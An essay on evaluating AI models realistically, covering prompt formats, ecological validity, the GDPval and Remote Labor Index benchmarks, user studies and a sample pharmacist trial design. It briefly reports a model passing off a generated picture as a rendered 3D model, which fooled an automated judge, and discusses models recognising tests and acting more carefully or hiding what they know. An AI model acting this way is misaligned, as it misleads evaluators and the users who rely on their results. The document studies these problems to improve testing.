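| Average of the formats | 76% | 72% | 71% | X | Typical use |
| Best format | 82% | 88% | 73% | Y | Greatest ability |
| Worst format | 62% | 52% | 68% | Z | Reliability |

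An average describes typical use only if its weights match how often users encounter each format. If 70% of customers photograph the timetable and 10% use each of the other formats, X's average is 67.6%, Y's is 60.0% and Z's is 71.6%. Z then ranks first, even though it ranks last when all formats are weighted equally.

To measure the most a model can do, as in a test for dangerous skills, an evaluator should use the format in which the model scores highest. But the highest of several scores is partly luck, so the evaluator should choose the format using some of the questions and report the score on the others. Habba and colleagues found that choosing the best label, separator and wording separately usually worked better than choosing the best complete prompt seen so far, which became reliable only after tens of millions of answers.

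Reporting the best result also rewards developers who make many attempts. Messing cites Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launching the model and published only the top scorer.

The score on the worst format suits a product that has to work whatever the user sends. This score will usually fall as the evaluator tries more formats, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of formats. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting percentiles of the score distribution instead. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile describes what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile describes what an inexperienced user might get.

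A good worst-format score doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Z scores at least 68% in every format, but it may miss different questions in each one, so the share it gets right in all four could be from 0% to 68%. If users need the same answer from a photograph as from a typed timetable, the evaluator should report that share too.

Separate labelled scores are the safest choice for comparing models, and ARC Prize now reports its two harnesses this way. They don't produce a single winner, but a company whose customers send photographs can use them to choose Z, and one that supplies timetables as JSON can use them to choose X. A developer can still advertise only its most favorable score, so each score should always appear with its format.

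## What ecological validity means and how to sample real tasks

In the timetable example, the best model depended on how many customers send photographs. An evaluator can find that out by sampling what customers send. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued for this kind of sampling in the mid-20th century. He also coined the term *ecological validity*, but gave it a different meaning.

### A cue and a sample

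Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing it signals. A distant tree casts a smaller image on the eye than a near one, so image size is a cue to distance, though an imperfect one because trees also differ in size.

Option length on a multiple-choice test is a similar cue. If the longest of four options is right 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, the correlation between being longest and being right is 0.2. The correlation would be zero if all four were right equally often. In this sense, ecological validity is a property of a cue in a particular environment, not of an experiment.

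*Representative design* was Brunswik's method for getting results that hold outside the experiment. Psychologists already sampled people from the population they wanted to describe, and Brunswik wanted them to sample situations as well. In a 1940s study, Brunswik interrupted one person at irregular intervals during everyday activities and asked them to estimate the size of whatever object was in view. A researcher who shows ten hand-picked objects in a laboratory tests only ten situations, however many people take part. Evaluators have the same problem when they ask thousands of questions with a single prompt template.

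The two ideas are connected because hand-picked situations can change how well a cue works. For example, a model may learn from benchmarks that long answer options tend to be right, but that cue doesn't help when a customer asks a question without giving any options.

### How the term changed

In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) follow the psychologist Kenneth Hammond in tracing the current meaning of "ecological validity" to a confusion between Brunswik's two ideas. Researchers now apply the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, and seldom define it. The confusion has also reached AI research. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models*, Malaviya (2025) cites Brunswik for the idea that experimental results should generalise to real-world contexts, which was the purpose of representative design.

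Holleman and colleagues' more serious complaint, beyond the word's change in meaning, is that researchers don't say what they mean by the "real world", so they can dismiss almost any experiment as unrealistic. One of their examples is a dispute from the end of the 19th century. Edward Thorndike had put hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was wrong with them.

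Holleman and colleagues recommend naming the specific context. Psychologists would study people's attention while they bake a cake with someone or sit in a waiting room, rather than "real-world attention", and then find out what the situations have in common.

This should be easier for AI evaluators, since a product has particular users and a particular interface. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) borrows three dimensions from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler: the context of the test, the response it measures and the stimuli it uses. If a travel company tests its assistant with real customer messages but makes it answer by picking a multiple-choice letter, the stimuli are realistic but the response isn't. Calling the whole test "ecologically valid" or "invalid" would hide that difference.

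### The dispute over realism

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether tests need to be realistic. Ulric Neisser warned in 1976 that an artificial experiment may differ from everyday life in crucial ways, which could make its results irrelevant to what researchers want to explain.

In 1989, Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder replied to the movement for studying memory in everyday settings. They argued that a realistic method doesn't guarantee that the results will generalize. So many things vary at once in everyday life that researchers may not be able to tell what caused a result, and then they can't tell where else to expect it.

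Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that some experiments don't need to resemble anything outside the laboratory. In Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys clung to a cloth model of a mother rather than a wire one that gave milk. Wild monkeys never meet such models, but the result contradicted the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them.

Neisser would presumably accept a test whose materials and situation match the ones people meet in daily life. Banaji and Crowder would accept an artificial test if its result also held elsewhere, and Mook would accept one that tested a theory or showed what can happen.

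How realistic an AI evaluation needs to be depends on the claim it supports. Few customers ask a chatbot to add two 100-digit numbers, but such sums helped to show how tokenization causes mistakes. Likewise, a test for a dangerous skill only has to show that a model has the skill. But a company that wants to know how often its assistant will be right needs a sample of its customers' requests, because a controlled experiment can't show how common each kind of request is. A sample from one company may predict little about another, though. Liao and Xiao note that realism can conflict with precise control and with generalising to other contexts.

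### From a population of tasks to a score

To build a test by sampling, an evaluator first defines the population of tasks, such as all the requests that customers sent to a travel assistant in June. The evaluator then draws tasks from it at random, keeps the original wording and attachments, and grades the results by the standards of the people who would use them. If the evaluator corrects spelling or fills in missing details, the test no longer represents what customers send.

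A random sample may contain too few of the rare tasks. If 5% of requests are about group bookings, a sample of 200 contains about ten of them. The evaluator can instead draw 100 group bookings and 100 other requests, and weight the two scores by 5% and 95%. An assistant that handles 60% of the group bookings and 90% of the rest then scores 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 90 = 88.5%, compared with 75% without the weights.

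Two benchmarks from October 2025 apply parts of this procedure to paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers office work in 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses freelance projects. Both papers describe their benchmarks as measuring "real-world, economically valuable" work, but the best model at launch scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

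| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Mostly digital occupations in large US sectors | Freelance work on the platform Upwork |
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly finished projects that freelancers sold to the researchers |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
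| A model succeeds if | An expert finds its work at least as good as a professional's | Most of three evaluators find it at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

### GDPval

OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and supplied a finished deliverable for each task, such as a report or spreadsheet. The population is well defined, but the tasks aren't a random sample of it because the professionals chose which parts of their work to use.

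For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's, without being told which is which. They could sometimes guess, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agree 71% of the time, and an automated grader agrees with them 66%.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report a score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. They caution that high scores wouldn't mean a model could replace people in these occupations. The model gets everything it needs for each task in one prompt, while an employee often has to ask what the client wants and search through irrelevant files.

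OpenAI measured part of this difference by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Its results on the original prompts therefore seem to overstate how well it would handle a brief request from a manager.

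### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work. They kept 43, excluding those that involved physical labour, a long wait for results or work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. Freelancers then sold them old projects, each with its brief, input files and finished work, for an average of $41. After review, 240 projects in 23 categories remained.

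The index is closer to Brunswik's idea than GDPval is, because most of its projects existed before anyone thought of using them as a test. But the exclusions changed the sample. Brand and Burnham point out that the index leans towards multimedia work because evaluators must be able to judge the output by looking at or listening to it.

The type of work is probably one reason models scored so much lower on this benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's later *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. This counts against project length, which Brand and Burnham also mention as an explanation.

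Evaluators in the original study agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure doesn't show that they judged more reliably, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

Better evidence for human grading comes from the Center for AI Safety's attempt to automate it. The Center built a judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering one from its own crude 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this.

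Scores have risen quickly. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, gives the top five on November 10:

| Model | Projects completed to the freelancer's standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | 17.1% |

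Part of the rise since launch comes from the harness. The first models had one hour per project. By mid-2026, models had up to 24 hours, ran in their own developers' coding agents, and had a second agent criticise their work before submission. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token. Without scores for an older model in the new harness, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

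### Requests from logs

A developer with an existing product can sample tasks from its logs, which contain requests in the users' own words. *WildBench* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) took 1,024 tasks from more than a million conversations between people and chatbots. A language model grades the answers using a checklist for each task. The conversations came from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats, so confidential business documents are probably rare in them.

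Logs also reflect what people already trust models to do. Suppose 30% of the travel company's customers need a refund, and the assistant correctly handles 20% of refund requests and 90% of other requests. On a fair sample of customers' needs, it would score 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 90 = 69%. But customers learn that it's bad at refunds and phone the company instead, until refunds make up only 5% of the log. The same assistant would score 86.5% on a benchmark drawn from that log.

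Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator of AI's impact on the economy, because people can take years to adopt a technology. This is one reason they started from occupations rather than from what people ask chatbots.

The interface also limits what the log can contain. If the assistant accepts only typed text, its log contains no photographed timetables, even if most customers would prefer to send them.

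### Tests for one profession or workplace

Evaluators can also ask people about their work. *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop with 23 journalism professionals to design a benchmark for their field. Journalists can describe tasks that they don't yet give to a chatbot, which chatbot logs would not include. But a workshop is a poor way to measure how common each task is, since people tend to remember difficult or unusual work. Some participants could keep a diary of their tasks for a few weeks, so that evaluators can weight each task by how often it occurs.

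Epoch AI chose a much smaller population, its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. That score included credit for partly meeting the requirements, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the work was good enough to use. In a later test of six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for an employee. These results are directly useful to Epoch, but an accounting firm can't learn much from them about its own work.

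### The formats of real work

Realistic tasks also come in particular formats, such as slides, spreadsheets and 3D models, and these can favor some models too. At GDPval's launch, GPT-5 did best when the deliverable was plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best with every other file type. Format may not explain all of this difference, because the text tasks came from different occupations than the other tasks, and OpenAI used different harnesses for the two companies' models. It ran its own models with search and coding tools, and ran Claude through Anthropic's web app.

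More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI then added a general instruction to check the layout of every file, which removed the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points. The original score was fair, since a client would have good reason to reject such a PDF. But a company that can fix the problem with one instruction would also want to know the second score.

Some obstacles in the Remote Labor Index were auxiliary demands, meaning that they came from the test rather than the work. Brand and Burnham explain that its desktop harness ran on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't work, so models had to use less capable programs. In the other harness, a separate model, Veo 3, made the videos, and its trouble with writing text counted against the model being tested. Real freelancers don't face these obstacles because they can choose their own software.

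### What the grader checks

A realistic task can still have a grader that checks only part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every knowledge-work benchmark report the type of work, the conditions, what the work must leave for the next person or system, and which part of that the score measures.

Hua and colleagues take one example from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The model has to write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua's team wrote one script that uploaded invented users, one that uploaded only the first record and one that scrambled the email addresses, and all three passed. When they added one more check, all three failed and the correct solution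 still passed.

They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that 13 could accept work with altered data. This does not show how often models make such mistakes. The scores could still be nearly right if models that pass usually upload the correct data.

Hua and colleagues call an unchecked requirement an *evaluation gap* if it is part of the task or of what the benchmark is claimed to measure. If only the wider job requires it, they call it a *scope boundary*, which isn't a flaw in the grading. In one GDPval task, the model creates a form for assessing the risk of grant applicants. The public grading checklist omits an exception for conflicts of interest that the prompt requires, which is a gap. It also omits whether the form would fit into an agency's approval process, but this is a scope boundary because the benchmark isn't presented as a test of that. The score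 can therefore be a sound measure of the form but weak evidence of how well the model would manage grants. Testing that would require a trial with the agency's staff.

### Few tasks and wide margins

Realistic tasks take a lot of experts' time to grade. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours. This limits how many tasks a benchmark can include, and having fewer tasks makes its scores less certain.

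Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but they can be estimated. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of 240 projects, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Its lead over the next model is far larger than chance would explain. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in second and third place, are one project apart. At launch, the ranking depended on a few successes per model, from two for Gemini 2.5 Pro to six for Manus.

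Scores for parts of a benchmark are even less certain. GDPval has only five public tasks per occupation, so the standard error for a single occupation can be as high as 22 points. Grading each task nine times makes the result for that task more reliable, but five tasks are still too few to represent an occupation.

These calculations also assume a random sample, which neither benchmark has. Freelancers chose which old projects to sell, and the researchers then rejected more than half of the 550 they collected. Mazeika and colleagues found that the remaining projects took about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. But the projects cover only 23 of the 64 categories, and a confidence interval can't show how models would do on the other 41.

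## Testing with real users and working conditions

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a model a complete brief and grade the work it returns. In everyday use, people leave out facts, change their minds, misread replies and edit the results. Some models may cope with this better than others, but a benchmark without users doesn't measure the difference.

### Medical advice with and without a person

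In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Participants imagined having a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

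The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
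| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave its advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's opening message left out important information in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

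An even larger loss came afterwards, when people wrote down their answers. About 34% of the models' suggested conditions were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final lists, so people chose among the suggestions little better than at random.

GPT-4o chose the right action 16 points more often than Llama 3 when the models were tested alone, but this lead practically disappeared when people used them. No group differed significantly from the control group.

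The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse than someone imagining one. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with users, and another test without users can't settle that question.

Even users with professional knowledge don't necessarily benefit from a capable model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

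### Simulated users

Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones, but in the medical study they were a poor substitute because they succeeded too often and their results varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten runs or in none.

Simulated users also didn't show which scenarios would give people trouble. If they predicted real users perfectly, a scenario that was 10 points easier than another for simulated users would also be 10 points easier for real ones, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions.

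Simulated users can also be too easily pleased or too helpful. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the user had asked for image files, but the simulated user called the result "perfect" even when the agent had only explained how to make them elsewhere. In another, a person wanted a finished Windows application, but the simulated user helped the agent debug it.

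Recorded conversations could help, but a recorded message may make no sense if a new agent acts differently from the original one. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) therefore uses recorded coding sessions to infer what each user wanted and under what conditions, then generates new replies. This makes the simulated user more flexible, but the replies are again a model's prediction of what a person would write.

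### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want gradually. To test how models handle this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 benchmark instructions into pieces in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one more fact per message.

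All 15 models did worse when the pieces of a task came in separate messages, losing an average of 39% of their original performance across six kinds of task. The paper also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative loss of only 28%, but its detailed results support the higher figure. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

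The losses differed between models. On programming tasks, o3 scored 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when given complete instructions, but 13 points lower when the instructions came in pieces.

The main effect was lower reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then stick to those guesses. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message raised GPT-4o's score only from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% with complete instructions.

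Coding agents may be less affected. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) reports a pilot in which an agent attempted 700 programming tasks in several steps. This roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the success rate. An agent can reread the files it has already written, which may keep it from losing track. The models were probably also better than those of early 2025, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

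Slinko and colleagues also studied 4,782 sessions of software engineers working with agents. In a third of them, the user sent at least three messages, often switching between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and running things. Three public collections of sessions had markedly different patterns. No single conversation would therefore be realistic for every benchmark, and the researchers recommend choosing a particular group of users and measuring what they do.

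### Vague, contradictory and impatient users

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, introduce RUT-Bench, which tests how agents handle imperfect requests. It has 234 tasks, such as changing a booking, each in seven versions. One version has an ideal user. In the others, the user leaves out details, adds irrelevant ones, refers to things that don't exist, switches goals, makes contradictory demands or is rude. The table gives the success rates of five of the 19 models for five of the versions:

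| Model | Ideal user | Missing details | Contradictory demands | Invented details | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 24.8% | 40.2% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.9% | 28.6% | 35.5% | 32.1% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 24.8% | 32.1% | 30.3% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.9% | 23.5% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 40.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.0% | 21.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 36.3% |

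Missing details caused the largest losses for most models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 scored almost the same with an ideal user, but DeepSeek scored 14 points lower than GLM-5.1 when the user invented details. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, although it is the most striking of many possible comparisons.

Even with an ideal user, no model reached 45%, partly because the scoring rule is strict. An agent that gets the right result still fails if it takes the steps in a forbidden order, and wrong order was the most common failure in the four models whose errors the researchers analysed. The drops in score between versions are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

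The version with missing details may also be unfair to careful models. The users' messages seem to be written in advance, so an agent that asks a sensible question may not get an answer. Yang and colleagues count relying on clarification as a weakness when the agent could have inferred the detail, but with a real customer, asking may be better than guessing.

The overall score also gives imperfect users too much weight. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and it put 22.6% in one of the imperfect categories. Those categories make up six sevenths of RUT-Bench. If they made up 22.6% of it, in equal shares, GPT-5.4's overall score would be about 42% instead of 37%.

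### Experienced programmers with and without AI

A test can also measure what people achieve with a model. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%, according to Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*. A survey of these developers would therefore have wrongly indicated that AI saved them time.

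Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows that AI changed how long the tasks took.

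METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data and finds speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall.

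METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) avoids some of these problems. Everyone had the same task, making a training script run faster, so nobody could hold back the tasks where AI helped most. Everyone used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares the two models on a single task and doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI.

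Time savings can also overstate gains in value, because developers may use AI for extra work that they wouldn't otherwise have considered worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May survey. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on an MIT and Wharton study of more than 100,000 developers. Agents that work alongside the developer increased the amount of code by 741%, but the number of software releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute this gap to human bottlenecks in the later stages of development.

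### Code that passes the tests

Maintainers usually review new code before a project adopts it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code, and they would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

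The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had actually adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 solutions, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

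Some rejections were for bugs and others for poor style. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, so a scoring rule that ignores quality favors GPT-5. Automatic tests can also reject acceptable solutions. OpenAI warns that they can be too strict, because developers often write them to check one particular solution. METR looked for wrongly rejected solutions in a small sample and found one for 1 of 27 problems.

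The models had only one attempt, while human developers can respond to a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

People often repair an agent's work before accepting it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes 25,264 code contributions by agents from mid-2025. In 79% of cases, a single developer read the code, fixed it where necessary and decided whether to merge it. Projects accepted about 81% of the contributions handled by one person, a much higher share than the maintainers in METR's study would have accepted. This does not contradict METR's result, because these developers had often requested the work themselves and could correct it before merging it.

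Researchers can use logs to measure how much AI-generated code people keep. In the *SWE-chat* (2026) sessions, 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the users' saved versions, and the rest was either rewritten by the agent or discarded by the user. According to *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), developers tend to either keep nearly all of an AI suggestion or delete it, and 56% of the recorded edits changed what the code did. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74% of the generated code.

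A change doesn't always mean the code was bad, because requirements change and people rewrite their own code. A better measure would be the total time to an accepted result, including the time people spend checking and repairing it.

### When a model recognises a test

People behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Martin Orne gave people pages of pointless sums and told them to tear up each finished page and start another. Many continued for hours, apparently because they assumed the experiment had a purpose. Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for the cues people use to infer what an experimenter expects.

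A model may also recognise a test from cues such as invented names, unusually tidy files or a user who is never confused. It might then be more careful than it would be with a customer. This matters most in tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent admits that it left a job unfinished. Tests of knowledge are less affected because recognising a test can't supply missing knowledge, though a model could still hide what it knows.

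Orne also suggested describing an experiment to people who weren't taking part and asking what they thought it was about. An evaluator can similarly show a model a mixture of test items and real requests and ask which are which. A model that can tell them apart may still treat them the same way, so the evaluator can then remove the suspected cues and check whether its behaviour changes.

### A test for hospital pharmacists

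Suppose four hospitals want to know whether a model can help their pharmacists answer questions about doses. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

The evaluators first write down the claim that pharmacists give a correct answer more often with the model than with their usual reference sources alone, and don't take longer. An answer is correct if the dose is within a range that experts accept. If a question lacks a necessary fact, such as a child's weight, the correct answer is to ask for it.

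The evaluators then draw 400 questions at random from the pharmacies' logs for the past six months, remove the patients' names and keep the abbreviations and spelling mistakes. High-risk questions, such as those about children or patients with kidney failure, make up 10% of the log. The evaluators raise their share to 25% of the sample but weight them at 10% in the overall score. Pharmacists also keep a diary for two weeks, in case they answer some kinds of question without logging them.

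Two senior pharmacists independently write an acceptable answer to each question, and a third settles disagreements. The evaluators use half the questions to choose a model and save the other half for the trial.

To choose the model, the evaluators test each of three candidates on the same facts in three formats: a typed message, a structured patient record and a photograph of a chart. They use the harness the hospitals would use, with the same dosing guidelines, calculator and access to patient records. This takes 5,400 answers (3 models × 3 formats × 200 questions × 3 runs). The evaluators weight the formats by how often pharmacists expect to use them, and correct the weights later if usage in the trial differs.

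Sixty pharmacists then take part in the trial. Each answers 40 questions, 20 with the model and 20 without, and a computer randomly decides which. Each of the 200 questions therefore gets about six answers with the model and six without. Pharmacists can't choose their questions, which prevents the task-selection problem METR had. The evaluators still have to report how many pharmacists refused to take part or dropped out.

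| Work | Assumed amount | Cost at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer key | 400 questions × 2 people × 15 minutes | $16,000 |
| Choosing the model | 5,400 answers at $0.20 each | $1,080 |
| Pharmacists' time in the trial | 2,400 answers × 6 minutes | $19,200 |
| Grading | 2,400 answers × 2 minutes | $6,400 |
| Total | | $42,680 |

If pharmacists get 85% right without the model and 90% with it, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points. Answers to the same question or by the same pharmacist tend to be similar, and if this doubles the variance, the margin grows to about 4 points. The trial would therefore probably detect a gain of 5 points, but not one of 2.

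The study is too small to show that the model is safe. If 1% of answers contain a dangerous error, there would be about 12 such errors in the 1,200 answers without the model. An increase to 18 with the model could easily be due to chance. To rule out such an increase, the hospitals would need a longer period of supervised use, with a second pharmacist checking every answer.

The evaluators mainly compare pharmacists with and without the model, but they also score the model alone on the same questions. If the model does better alone than the pharmacists do with it, the evaluators can check the transcripts, as Bean and colleagues did, to see whether the pharmacists left out facts or rejected correct advice. They can also check whether pharmacists do worse with the model than without it on the questions it gets wrong alone, which would suggest that the pharmacists trust it too much.

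Running the trial in a quiet room would be easier but would leave out the interruptions of a normal shift, so the evaluators could hold half the sessions at the pharmacists' usual desks, with the phone on. Pharmacists who know they are in a trial may still check the model's answers more carefully than usual, which is another reason for the supervised period.

The report gives accuracy and time with and without the model, including margins of error, and lists dangerous errors separately. It also gives the results for high-risk questions and for each format, and the exact versions of the model and harness. Its conclusion applies only to dosing questions at these four hospitals. When the developer releases a new version, the evaluators can repeat the model-only test for a few hundred dollars, but they would need new sessions with pharmacists to find out whether people use the new version as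 well as the old one.
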